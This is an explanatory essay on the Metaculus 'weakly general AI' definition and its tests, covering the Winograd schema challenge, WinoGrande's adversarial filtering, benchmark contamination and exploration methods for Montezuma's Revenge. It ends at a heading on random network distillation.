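# Testing for broad human-level AI with Winograd schemas, Montezuma's Revenge and exam scores

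## Why define general AI by a list of tests?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people handle, rather than a single job such as playing chess or translating text. Researchers have pursued the idea since the field began but have never agreed on what would count as reaching it. One of the best-known attempts to define it is a question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events and earn points for accuracy. Since January 2020, users have forecast when a single AI system will be able to pass four tests: a text conversation in which it comes across as human, a set of pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas, the mathematics section of the SAT (a US university admissions exam), and the Atari video game Montezuma's Revenge. Metaculus now calls such a system "weakly general AI".

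### Three ways to make the idea checkable

If one person expects AGI by 2030 and another by 2060, they may disagree about technology, or they may mean different things by "AGI". Nobody can tell which until both say what evidence they would accept. An operational definition specifies that evidence as a procedure with a yes-or-no result. Without such a definition, nobody can score their forecasts later either.

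The software researcher Matuschak calls "AGI" an essentially ambiguous term. He counts GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, as "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", because on short intellectual tasks it almost always did as well as a well-educated teenager or better. By that standard, AGI had arrived by 2023. Yet Toner writes in *The term AGI is almost useless* that serious people announced its arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still placed it a decade or more away. She explains that AI abilities are jagged, very strong in some areas and weak in others, so different definitions of AGI could be met at widely separated times. Vagueness did less harm when people could assume that all the definitions would be met at the same time.

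Some definitions go by economic role. They count an AI as general if it can do most paid human work, or if it changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did (usually called "transformative AI"). These definitions are probably closest to what people care about, but they are hard to verify. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* describes a case in which an AI system of 2026 sets off the economic transformation, although a system of 2025 could already have done so. Whether the 2025 system counts as transformative depends on what firms and governments happened to do, as well as on what the system could do. Surveys of researchers have a related problem, because the event being forecast is far off and loosely specified. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey of machine-learning researchers, went back to people who had answered an earlier survey about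 "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that match human workers. Their combined forecast for an even chance of it moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small to rule out chance, and the respondents could not have observed anything in the meantime that showed which date was better.

A single test is much easier to check than a list. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass as a person in typed conversation. He thought one test could be enough because questions and answers can bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* For decades people thought passing was nearly impossible and would be a strong sign of general intelligence. The Wozniak test, which a reader describes in the discussion of *The problem with the current state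 of AGI definitions*, requires a robot to enter a random American home, brew coffee with the machine it finds there, and serve it to a human. The robot may not have a built-in coffee maker. The rule is there because a machine can pass a single test by taking a shortcut, so the designer has to anticipate every shortcut.

A list of tests reduces this risk. A trick for solving pronoun puzzles doesn't help in a video game, so a program that passes both tests probably didn't use the same trick for both. The list can also use existing tests, which already have scoring rules and human results. However, whoever writes the list decides which abilities matter, and any they leave out go untested.

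### Some terms from testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand pronoun puzzles with one point for each right answer. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems with each other or with people. A threshold is the score needed to pass, such as 900 of those thousand points.

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same tasks, and it depends heavily on which people are tested. A chess program may beat any typical adult and still lose to every grandmaster. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* criticizes many definitions of AGI for requiring feats only a genius could manage, which would exclude almost everyone. It argues that such definitions usually come from wanting a machine that can do anything any human can do.

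Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability people take it to measure. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* illustrates poor validity with the line, "On the wrong benchmark, a calculator is superintelligent." Skill at arithmetic is decent evidence of a schoolchild's wider ability but no evidence of a calculator's, so a test that works on people may not work on machines.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. A model trained on an old SAT paper and its answer key can reproduce the answers without doing any mathematics. Saturation occurs when leading systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. If five models each get 98 or 99 questions right out of 100, their order is mostly luck.

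### The question of January 2020

On 18 January 2020, a Metaculus user posted the question now cited as Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. It closes on 1 January 2200 unless it is resolved sooner. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* contains the full original wording, which was slightly different.

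The author cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2040, while a fifth put even odds at 2100 or later. He hoped that forecasters could narrow the range, and he conceded that AGI is "rather difficult to precisely define". Metaculus already had a question about parity between humans and machines in one particular adversarial test. For the new question he wanted "a definition that connects more closely with established benchmarks for various capabilities", and he remarked that it set "an arguably somewhat lower bar". So he chose the list largely because people could check it, and did not mean it as a theory of intelligence.

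The definition covers "a single unified software system" that can do the following:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the silver prize in the Loebner Prize, a former annual contest for humanlike conversation programs.
- It scores 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, for instance the "Winogrande" data set, or on a comparable set where people also score at least 90%.
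- It reaches the 75th percentile of that year's human students on the full mathematics section of a standard SAT from about 2015 to 2020 (a score of 600 in 2016). It works only from images of the exam pages, and its training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Other mathematics problems are fair game in training as long as they are arguably distinct from SAT exams.
- It learns Montezuma's Revenge from the picture on the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

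The author wrote that all four tests are "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". The SAT condition fits that description a bit awkwardly, since about three in four students score below the 75th percentile, but it is clear enough that he had in mind an educated adult rather than a champion.

The system should also be "unified", meaning integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd schema, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays Montezuma's Revenge. The author included this requirement to exclude a system "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one of the tasks, not to test introspection.

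This excludes four separate programs behind one menu, but it seems to allow a single large language model that a developer has trained further on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and Montezuma's Revenge. That model could handle all of these tasks and talk about them, and we would still know nothing about how it does on a fifth task. Critics of the question have raised this objection, and I don't see an answer to it in the text. A defender could reply that the conversation test can cover any subject and so catches a system with only a few narrow skills, but then the definition relies mostly on one of its four tests to show generality.

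The author allowed two ways to settle the question. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets the criteria, or the developers of an existing system can make a "confident credible statement" that it can meet them, without anyone having to run the tests. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith decide by majority vote. The official date is the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report described the system and its capabilities. A panel could therefore decide that weakly general AI had arrived in an earlier year.

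The weakness of relying on developers is that they profit from the claim. Traders raised a similar worry about *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold whose creator planned to settle it by the agreement of "industry experts". One trader compared this to asking car salesmen how good the car is. On Metaculus, the word "credible" and the three-person vote offer some protection. Still, developers have little reason to stage a Loebner-style contest or an Atari run under these exact conditions, so a statement from them may be the only evidence available.

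### How the wording changed

The new name, "weakly general AI", was in use by 19 April 2022, when *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) quoted the blogger Scott Alexander on the Metaculus forecast for it. Alexander explained that the phrase meant a single system that can do several impressive things AI could not yet do, but that is not necessarily equivalent to humans, let alone superintelligent.

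A copy from March 2023, which circulated as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), shows that the edit replaced "An artificial general intelligence" with "AI system" and removed the passage in which the author gave his reason for the definition. The four criteria, the explanation of "unified" and the resolution rule stayed word for word the same. The same tests therefore defined AGI under the first title and something explicitly weaker under the next, which matters when comparing old and new headlines about "the Metaculus AGI forecast".

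Neither version explains the change. A plausible reason is that Metaculus needed to distinguish this question from its more demanding one about the first "general AI system", and the author had admitted from the start that his bar was somewhat low.

The other change, a substantive one, removed the limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. The limit was still there in March 2023 but is missing from a copy from February 2026, which keeps the condition about images of the exam pages. The reason for the removal is also unclear, though there was a practical case for it. A commenter on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* guessed that every current language model had SAT questions somewhere in its training data, and that nobody would remove them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". Outsiders could hardly have checked compliance either, since companies rarely publish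 their training data.

However, people had made forecasts knowing about the limit, and those who expected a late date had partly relied on it. Some of them also thought the limit served a purpose, because a system that needs huge numbers of examples to do well on an exam is less general than one that does not. The limit was an imperfect guard against contamination. Read literally, it would have let a developer train on the exam used for the test, as long as the developer used no more than eight others. Without the limit, the SAT criterion is easier to meet, and a pass is weaker evidence of mathematical reasoning.

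### What each test was meant to sample

The author never spelled out which ability each test stands for, but the conditions he attached allow a fair reconstruction.

In Montezuma's Revenge the player guides an explorer through rooms full of ladders, keys and traps, and points are rare. The system gets only the screen and the ordinary controls, not the game's internal memory, so it must recognise what it sees and act on it. The cap of 100 hours also tests how fast the system learns. A program that needs years of simulated play fails even if it ends up playing perfectly. Montezuma's Revenge is the only item on the list that requires the system to learn a skill from its own experience.

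SAT mathematics requires reasoning in several steps on problems written for people. The condition about images also tests whether a system can read diagrams and printed formulas. The original limit on training exams was presumably meant to separate reasoning from recall. A percentile threshold compares the system directly with human test-takers, which a number of correct answers alone would not do.

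The conversation test samples breadth. *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test* points out that it is also the only adversarial test of the four, because a judge can notice a weakness and press on it, while an exam paper stays the same whatever the candidate does. The post rates it the hardest criterion for that reason. How hard it is in practice depends on the judges. The computer scientist Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, examined the first Loebner competition and concluded that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest, so the criterion's phrase "of the type that would win" now refers to a defunct event. Metaculus administrators have since said that they read the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. As evidence, they cited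 judges in earlier contests who had put Winograd schemas to the programs, which means that two of the four tests overlap.

Winograd schemas sample the everyday knowledge that people use to understand a sentence. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes them as multiple-choice questions that require knowledge about the world. For example, when someone pours water from a jug into a glass until it is full, "it" refers to the glass, but changing "full" to "empty" makes "it" refer to the jug. Readers make this switch effortlessly. Both nouns fit grammatically, so they rely on knowing how pouring works. The author asked for a "robust" version of the challenge, which allows for the possibility that a program might pick the right noun without that knowledge.

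## What do Winograd schemas test, and what did it mean when machines solved them?

A program scored 90.1% on the original Winograd Schema Challenge two months before the Metaculus question appeared, so on a loose reading of the question's criterion, a machine had already passed this test. The challenge's three creators had expected a program to need something like human common sense to score that high, but two of them later concluded that they had been wrong.

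### How a schema works

The Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, which he considered hard to score and easy to game. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis discussed a sentence about city councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen.

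Levesque's own first example, now the standard one, is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy. If the last word is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. As with the jug and the glass, a reader chooses by knowing, roughly, that an object won't go into a container if the object is too big or the container too small.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, set out the conditions for a valid schema:

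- The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
- Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
- The natural reading of the pronoun differs between the two sentences.
- The basic meanings of the words don't settle the answer. A sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant fails this condition, since pills can't be pregnant.
- Word association doesn't settle it either. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can pick the racecar just because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.
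- Both sentences sound natural, ideally so natural that a reader wouldn't notice the ambiguity.

The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the most recently mentioned noun would answer "suitcase" for both trophy sentences, which is right for "small" and wrong for "large", so it has a 50% chance of being right on whichever sentence comes up. The same holds for a program that uses any other cue that ignores the changed word, such as a preference for the subject of the sentence. These programs would also score 50% if they were tested on both sentences of every pair. If a point were given only for getting both sentences right, they would score zero, and random guessing would score 25%.

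Under the usual rule, random guessing earns 50% on average, because there are two possible answers. People should get close to 100%, since the answer to a good schema is obvious to them, but in practice they score somewhat lower. One study found 92.1% on 143 schemas, and another found 96.5% by taking the majority answer of three crowd workers. A third reported 86.5% in a footnote, without describing its method.

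Good schemas are hard to write. Ernest Davis of New York University, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three an hour. He and his colleagues gave up on a promising one that said Tom's books are full of mistakes and some of them are quite "foolish" (the mistakes) or "worthless" (the books). "Foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book", so a program could find the answer by word association. The version that most researchers use has only 273 sentences, and researchers later found that simple association solves 37 of them. Kocijan and colleagues argue that the collection was big enough for its original purpose, because a hundred questions easily separate a program that guesses from a person who scores 95%. But they admit that a hundred or so schemas can't cover common sense.

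### From guessing to 90%

The challenge ran as a competition only once, at a 2016 AI conference. The six entrants faced a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems, which the organisers took mostly from published writing. Unlike Winograd schemas, these problems don't come in pairs, so a program can sometimes solve them using sentence structure instead of knowledge. The best entry still scored only 58%. If every problem had offered exactly two nouns, random guessing would score at least that well about one time in eight, so with six entrants the result is consistent with luck. The software company Nuance had offered US$25,000 for accuracy close to the human range of 92–96%, but withdrew the prize in 2018 (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023, *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality*).

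Most of the 2016 entrants had written knowledge into their programs by hand, including only what the published examples required. A later system shows that this approach was limited by the automatic translation of sentences into logic. It solved 84.2% of the schemas when a person did the translation and supplied the background facts, but fewer than half when a program did the translation.

The successful programs skipped the translation. They used language models, which assign a probability to each word given the surrounding text. A model learns these probabilities in pretraining, from a very large collection of ordinary writing. In 2018 Trinh and Le used one to answer schemas by putting each candidate noun in the pronoun's place and choosing the more probable sentence. If $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are the words of the sentence with candidate $c$ in place, its score is

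$$S(c)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A variant adds up only the terms for the words after the candidate. For the trophy sentence, it compares the probability of "is too large" after "because the trophy" with its probability after "because the suitcase". This prevents a noun from scoring higher merely because it is common. Trinh and Le reached 63.7% on the 273 sentences, and OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 70.7% in 2019, also without any training on pronoun problems.

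The next step was fine-tuning, or training a pretrained model further on examples of a particular task. The model is given a sentence with a gap and the two candidates, and training adjusts it until the right candidate tends to score higher. In May 2019 Kocijan, then a graduate student at Oxford, and his co-workers fine-tuned Google's model BERT on two sets of pronoun problems, a large one that they generated automatically from Wikipedia and one of about 1,900 problems written by undergraduates. The fine-tuned model scored 72.5%.

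Models' scores depended a lot on how the task was worded. A 2018 benchmark recast schemas as true-or-false questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and systems built on BERT did no better than if they had always given the most common answer. Kocijan's group found that a model did much better on the same problems when the group turned them back into a choice between two nouns.

In November 2019, *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reported a score of 90.1%, or 246 of the 273 sentences. One fewer would have put it below 90%. The model was RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, fine-tuned on a large new set of pronoun problems. BERT fine-tuned only on the undergraduates' problems had scored 72.2%, and RoBERTa fine-tuned on those same problems scored 83.1%. So better pretraining seems to account for about eleven of the eighteen points gained, and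 the new problems for the other seven.

### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues doubted that a score of 90% proved common sense, because they suspected that models were exploiting accidental patterns in the test, which even careful experts introduce when they write many similar questions. So they built a new data set, WinoGrande.

Crowd workers wrote the WinoGrande questions as pairs of sentences, for 40 cents per pair. Each worker had to use a topic word drawn from a random article on the how-to site WikiHow, which made the sentences less repetitive. Each sentence had to be 15–30 words long and share at least 70% of its words with the other sentence in its pair. Some pairs were about two people of the same gender, and others were about two objects. Three other workers then checked every question. A question passed if most of them answered it correctly, if they agreed that one answer was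 clearly more plausible, and if the words next to the gap didn't give the answer away. About 53,000 of 77,000 questions passed.

The next stage was adversarial filtering, in which the designers use a model to find the questions that are too easy for the wrong reasons and then delete them. Their algorithm, AfLite, needs each question as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text. To get these, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discarded those, and ran the remaining 47,000 through the model. AfLite then works as follows:

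1. Pick 10,000 questions at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict from the embedding alone whether the first or the second option is right. Use it to predict the answers to all the other questions.
2. Do this 64 times, with a new random selection each time.
3. For each question, work out what fraction of these predictions were correct.
4. Delete the 500 questions with the highest fractions, as long as each is at least 75%.
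5. Repeat the whole process on the questions that remain. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500, or when fewer than 10,000 are left.

The reasoning is that such a simple classifier can't be working out who did what to whom, so if it keeps getting a question right, some regularity in the data must be revealing the answer. In one deleted pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" either exciting or dull. A classifier can answer correctly by matching the pleasant word with the thing he loves and the unpleasant word with the thing he ignores. In a pair that was kept, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had either less or more time to get ready for school. Here neither name has a pleasant or unpleasant association to match.

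Before filtering, the question embeddings formed visibly different clusters depending on whether the answer was option one or option two. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between the clusters, was 2.53. Deleting questions at random reduced it to 2.51, a filter that used word counts reduced it to 2.42, and AfLite reduced it to 0.12.

This left 12,282 questions, with 1,767 reserved for the test. People got 94.0%, again by majority vote of three workers, so a single person would probably score a little lower. RoBERTa got 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, including those AfLite had deleted. When given only the words next to the gap, it got 50.0%.

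The clearest comparison between the old set and the new one uses the version of RoBERTa trained on the undergraduates' problems, which scored 83.1% on the original 273 sentences and 58.9% on WinoGrande. AfLite used RoBERTa's own embeddings to filter out problems, so the new set was bound to be hard for RoBERTa in particular. For that reason, I wouldn't attribute the whole difference to missing common sense.

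RoBERTa stayed at chance when trained on only the 9,248 filtered questions, but reached 74.7% when trained on 10,234 questions from the full collection. The questions that AfLite removed as biased must therefore have taught the model something useful for the questions that passed. We can't tell from the scores alone whether many of the removed questions were good training examples or some of the bias survived the filter.

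Kocijan and colleagues judge the result more harshly and say that many of the filtered questions aren't Winograd schemas at all. In one, a doctor diagnoses one man with bipolar disorder and another with anxiety, and the question is which of them had terrible nerves. In another, square tablecloths fail to cover round tables, and the question is which were square. They also counted 56% of the filtered questions as missing their twin, while Sakaguchi's team had said about a third. Shallow cues are guaranteed to cancel out only when both twins are present.

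### Which result met the 90% criterion?

| System | Trained on pronoun problems? | Original 273 sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (May 2019) | Yes | 72.5% | – |
| RoBERTa (November 2019) | Yes | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | No | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| Unicorn (2021) | Yes | – | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | No | – | 87.5% |
| People | – | 92.1–96.5% | 94.0% |

RoBERTa was the first model to score above 90% on the original set of 273 sentences, after fine-tuning on WinoGrande rather than on the sentences themselves. But Metaculus asks for a "robust" version of the challenge and gives WinoGrande as its example. In the survey by Kocijan and colleagues, the first score above 90% on WinoGrande came from Unicorn, within two years of the data set's release. Researchers had fine-tuned Unicorn on WinoGrande and several other common-sense benchmarks. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, a 2025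 paper on translating the questions, says the translated set is needed partly because success in English may not carry over to other languages.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are more relevant to a definition that requires one unified system, because nobody had fine-tuned them for pronoun puzzles. GPT-3 came within two points of the threshold on the original set. GPT-4 came within three on WinoGrande, with a few solved examples in its prompt. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) takes the GPT-4 figure from OpenAI's report.

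By January 2025, general-purpose models were scoring well above 90% on the original challenge. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 195 questions from the challenge, without solved examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made three errors (98.5% correct), and OpenAI's o1 made five at its highest setting. Nineteen of the 24 scored above 90%, and the weakest, Mistral Small, scored 80%. Later models have probably done better, and at least one has very likely scored above 90% on WinoGrande without fine-tuning.

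When models score close to 100%, faulty questions can matter as much as the models' own faults. Vendrow and colleagues started with 200 questions and inspected every one that at least one model got wrong. They removed five as badly written and found no errors in the answer key. Bad questions explained only about 10% of the models' errors, compared with around 90% on some of the arithmetic benchmarks they examined. Their method would miss a bad question if every model's answer happened to match the key, so the true number could be higher than five.

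WinoGrande is less clean. Gevers and colleagues rejected 82 of its 1,267 validation questions, about 6%, for bad grammar or because a web search could give the answer away. Questions that are easy to look up wouldn't trouble a human reader, so the rejected 6% can't be equated with the 6% that people get wrong. Still, with this many flawed questions, a gap of two or three points around the 90% threshold doesn't mean much.

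### Did the machines have common sense?

Kocijan and colleagues argue that the challenge depended on two assumptions, both of which they now think are false. The first was that a system that could solve schemas would have a reasonable amount of common-sense knowledge and be able to reason with it. The second was that such a system could also act intelligently in general. They had reasons to want the opposite conclusion, since two of them, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque build the challenge, and Kocijan had set the record of May 2019.

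They think the designers were wrong to assume that a machine must resolve "it" in the trophy sentence as people do, by knowing about objects and containers. A model may have learned enough patterns in text to choose the right noun without being able to use the same facts elsewhere. Someone who understands that a large object won't fit in a small container can also use this to pack a box or follow a film, while a model fine-tuned on pronoun problems might only be able to interpret the pronoun. The schemas also test a narrow range of knowledge. Only one deals with what people know about other people's beliefs, and hardly any involve crafts or farming.

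The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted something like this in an email to Davis in February 2011. He liked Winograd's sentence but thought it was one type of example among thousands. He expected the challenge to attract clever engineers who would find tricks for this one kind of puzzle "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". The researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge, which is more or less what happened.

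Sakaguchi and colleagues provide part of a decent reply. They tested whether training on WinoGrande helped with COPA, a benchmark that involves picking the more plausible cause or effect of an event. RoBERTa scored 86.4% after fine-tuning on COPA alone and 90.6% when it had trained on WinoGrande first. That gain would be hard to explain if the model had learned only a trick for pronouns. Sakaguchi and colleagues were cautious about the result, because both benchmarks might share the same kinds of accidental pattern.

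GPT-3 strengthens the reply. It scored 88.3% as a by-product of learning to predict text in general, and it could also do many other language tasks, whereas Hofstadter had expected narrow tricks. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the most detailed study of shortcuts in schema-solving covered only systems with task-specific training, so it doesn't apply to models like GPT-3. They also think large language models would probably solve schemas in areas the collection leaves out.

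So Hofstadter seems to have been right that solving the puzzles wouldn't settle whether a program understands them, but at least partly wrong about what kind of program would solve them. How much the general-purpose models know is a separate question, and the answer depends on how they perform when the test changes.

### Rewording the sentences

A model that can work out why the trophy doesn't fit should still be able to when the sentence is reworded. Gevers and colleagues reworded WinoGrande's validation questions so that the gap came at the end. They had language models draft the new versions, then chose among the drafts and corrected them by hand. All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the new versions. The best, Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, fell from 78% to 70%, and the others lost between 6 and 12 points.

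The scoring changed along with the wording, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the rewording alone. For the original sentences, the researchers compared the probability of the words after the gap, as in Trinh and Le's variant. The reworded sentences had nothing after the gap, so they compared the probability of the candidate nouns themselves. This again lets a common word win because it is common, which may explain some of the drop. The researchers prefer a different explanation, that the new scoring measures the choice of noun more directly and the old one overstated the models' ability. The method also seems to understate the ability of at least one model. Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters got 66% on the original sentences here, against the 83.7% its developers reported.

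In a more informative comparison, the researchers also reworded 100 sentences from the original Winograd Schema Challenge and scored them in the same two ways. On these the ten models lost between 18 and 32 points, much more than on WinoGrande. Contamination explains this difference more easily than the switch in scoring, which affected both sets. One large public collection of training text contains 58% of the original challenge's sentences, while only about 1% of WinoGrande's validation questions had turned up online. A sample of 100 is small, but the pattern held for every model.

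Memorized answers can't fully explain the gap between the two wordings, however. The Pythia models' training data, which is public, contained none of the WinoGrande validation questions. Yet as the models grew from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, their score on the original wording rose from 54% to 63%, while their score on the new wording stayed at 52–53%.

All of these models are small or old even by the standards of 2025, and none of them was allowed to reason in writing before answering. The models that Vendrow and colleagues tested were, and they scored far higher, though on the familiar wording. Some of their errors still look like the result of the old shallow cues. In one question, a man who can't find a spoon stirs his coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it" gets full of ink. "It" is the coffee, but most of the models failed the question, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.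 Ink is mentioned with pens far more often than with coffee.

### Asking for explanations

In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others proposed that a program should have to explain each choice of noun, so that it couldn't pass on tricks alone. The organisers decided against this because they saw no clear way to grade the explanations. Kocijan and colleagues suspect that if explanations had been required, machines would have taken longer to beat the challenge and people would now be arguing about the grading.

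Researchers later built three data sets to try the idea. For two of them, they collected explanations from crowd workers. For the third, WinoLogic, they derived each answer in formal logic and then rewrote the derivation in plain English. The data sets were used to test whether systems that chose the right noun could also recognise the right reason for it. As of 2022, the systems apparently couldn't. This is better evidence for Hofstadter's view than the accuracy scores are, because a person who resolves the trophy sentence can easily say why.

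That finding predates GPT-4, and current models will produce a fluent explanation when asked. The Metaculus definition takes up Ortiz's proposal in a way, since under its "unified" clause the system should be able to explain its reasoning on a schema. But it sets no standard for a good explanation, and the recent scores don't provide one either. Vendrow and colleagues had most of their models reason step by step but counted only the final answers, so a model that chose the right noun for a bad reason was still marked correct.

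## Why was Montezuma's Revenge hard for learning programs, and how did they master it?

By 2018, before Metaculus put Montezuma's Revenge on its list, learning programs could find most of the 24 rooms in the game's first level. Some have since found all 24. But the well-known results either took longer than the 100 hours of play the question allows or relied on saved games, which a player using the standard controls doesn't have.

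### The game

Robert Jaeger designed Montezuma's Revenge, and Parker Brothers published it in 1984 for the Atari 2600 and several other machines. The first level is a pyramid of 24 rooms joined by ladders, passages and locked doors. The player controls an explorer who needs keys to open the doors and loses a life by touching a skull or snake or falling too far.

The opening room shows the difficulty, because the player earns no points before reaching a key on the far left. The explorer starts on a high platform and has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a ledge on the right, climb down a second ladder, run back across the floor, jump over a rolling skull, climb a third ladder and jump for the key. The key is worth 100 points and opening a door with it earns another 300, according to *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*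 (2026). Later rewards are also far apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) puts the gaps at hundreds of steps even for a player who makes no mistakes.

Researchers usually run the game in the Arcade Learning Environment, software from 2013 that turns Atari games into tasks for learning programs. The learning program gets a picture of the screen and chooses a joystick action, then gets the next picture and any points earned. In the usual setup, each picture is grey and 84 by 84 pixels, and the program sees the last four together so it can tell which way things are moving. It holds each action for four frames.

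Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using a numerical reward such as these points. The reward in Montezuma's Revenge is sparse, meaning that random play almost never earns it.

### Why random play fails

In 2015, researchers at Google DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari games well from the screen alone. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, as Carlson (2026) recounts in *TopoExplore*.

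DQN estimates how many points each action will eventually lead to. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one in case it turns out better. This is enough in games where random play soon scores points, because the program can then repeat whatever worked. In Montezuma's Revenge the program doesn't score any points, so its estimates stay near zero and don't help it choose where to go.

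A small calculation with invented numbers shows how bad the odds are. Suppose that getting the key takes 20 correct choices in a row, and that random play has a one in three chance of making each of them. The chance of success on any one attempt is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{20}\approx\frac{1}{3.5\text{ billion}}$$

DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game. If an attempt lasts 400 frames, that allows 500,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 in 7,000. If the key were half as far away, at ten choices, the program would find it about eight times in the same number of attempts. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, found a similar effect in a simple artificial environment, where the running time of standard methods grows exponentially with the number of states between rewards.

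### What 100 hours means in frames

Researchers measure training in frames, so the limit in the Metaculus criterion needs converting. The game runs at 60 frames a second, which makes 100 hours

$$100\times 3600\times 60 = 21.6\text{ million frames}$$

or 5.4 million decisions if the program holds each action for four frames. The 200 million frames that DQN used became the customary budget for Atari experiments, and they come to about 926 hours. A program that needs the whole of that budget to find the rooms is more than nine times over the limit.

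The criterion sets the limit at the "equivalent" of 100 hours, so running many copies of the game at once doesn't get around it. A hundred copies that each run for an hour use up the whole allowance.

The limit is generous by human standards. According to *Atari early*, by AI Impacts, the people whose scores DeepMind compared with DQN's were apparently professional game testers. They practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes each. AI Impacts doubts that they were top players, because a quick search turned up higher scores for several games. Claims of beating human performance on Atari usually refer to a baseline of this kind.

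### Pseudo-counts

If points are too rare to guide the program, the designer can add a second reward for reaching unfamiliar places. The simplest way is to count how often the program has been in each state and give a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. This fails on Atari because each state is a whole screen, and almost no screen exactly repeats. If a skull has moved by one pixel, the program treats the screen as a new state with a count of zero.

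Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate that carries over between similar screens. They used a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen based on the screens it has already seen. Let $\rho$ be the probability of screen $x$ now, and $\rho'$ the probability that the model would assign to $x$ after seeing it one more time. If the model were simply counting, and had seen $x$ on $\hat N$ occasions out of $\hat n$, these would be

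$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'=\frac{\hat N+1}{\hat n+1}$$

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

A familiar screen hardly changes the model, so $\rho'$ is close to $\rho$ and the pseudo-count is large. The program then receives a bonus on top of the game's points:

$$R^+=\beta\,(\hat N+0.01)^{-1/2},\qquad \beta=0.05$$

The 0.01 prevents division by zero. A new screen earns a bonus of 0.5. If seeing a screen once more would raise its probability from 1% to 2%, its pseudo-count is about 1 and the bonus is 0.05. If the probability would rise only from 1% to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99 and the bonus is 0.005.

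Bellemare's team added this bonus to a modified DQN. Within 50 million frames, the program was consistently reaching 15 of the 24 rooms, and by 100 million frames one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points. Most earlier programs had averaged close to zero and never seen most of the level. But 50 million frames is 231 hours of play, so by then the program had used more than twice the allowance and still had nine rooms to find.

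The pseudo-counts don't have to be accurate for this to work. In a test on Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road, the chicken stood at its starting position about 140,000 times and reached the top of the screen 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these figures, but they were still higher for the starting position, which is enough to direct the program towards the rarer place. The density model was also quite crude, and *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced it with neural networks.

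### Random network distillation

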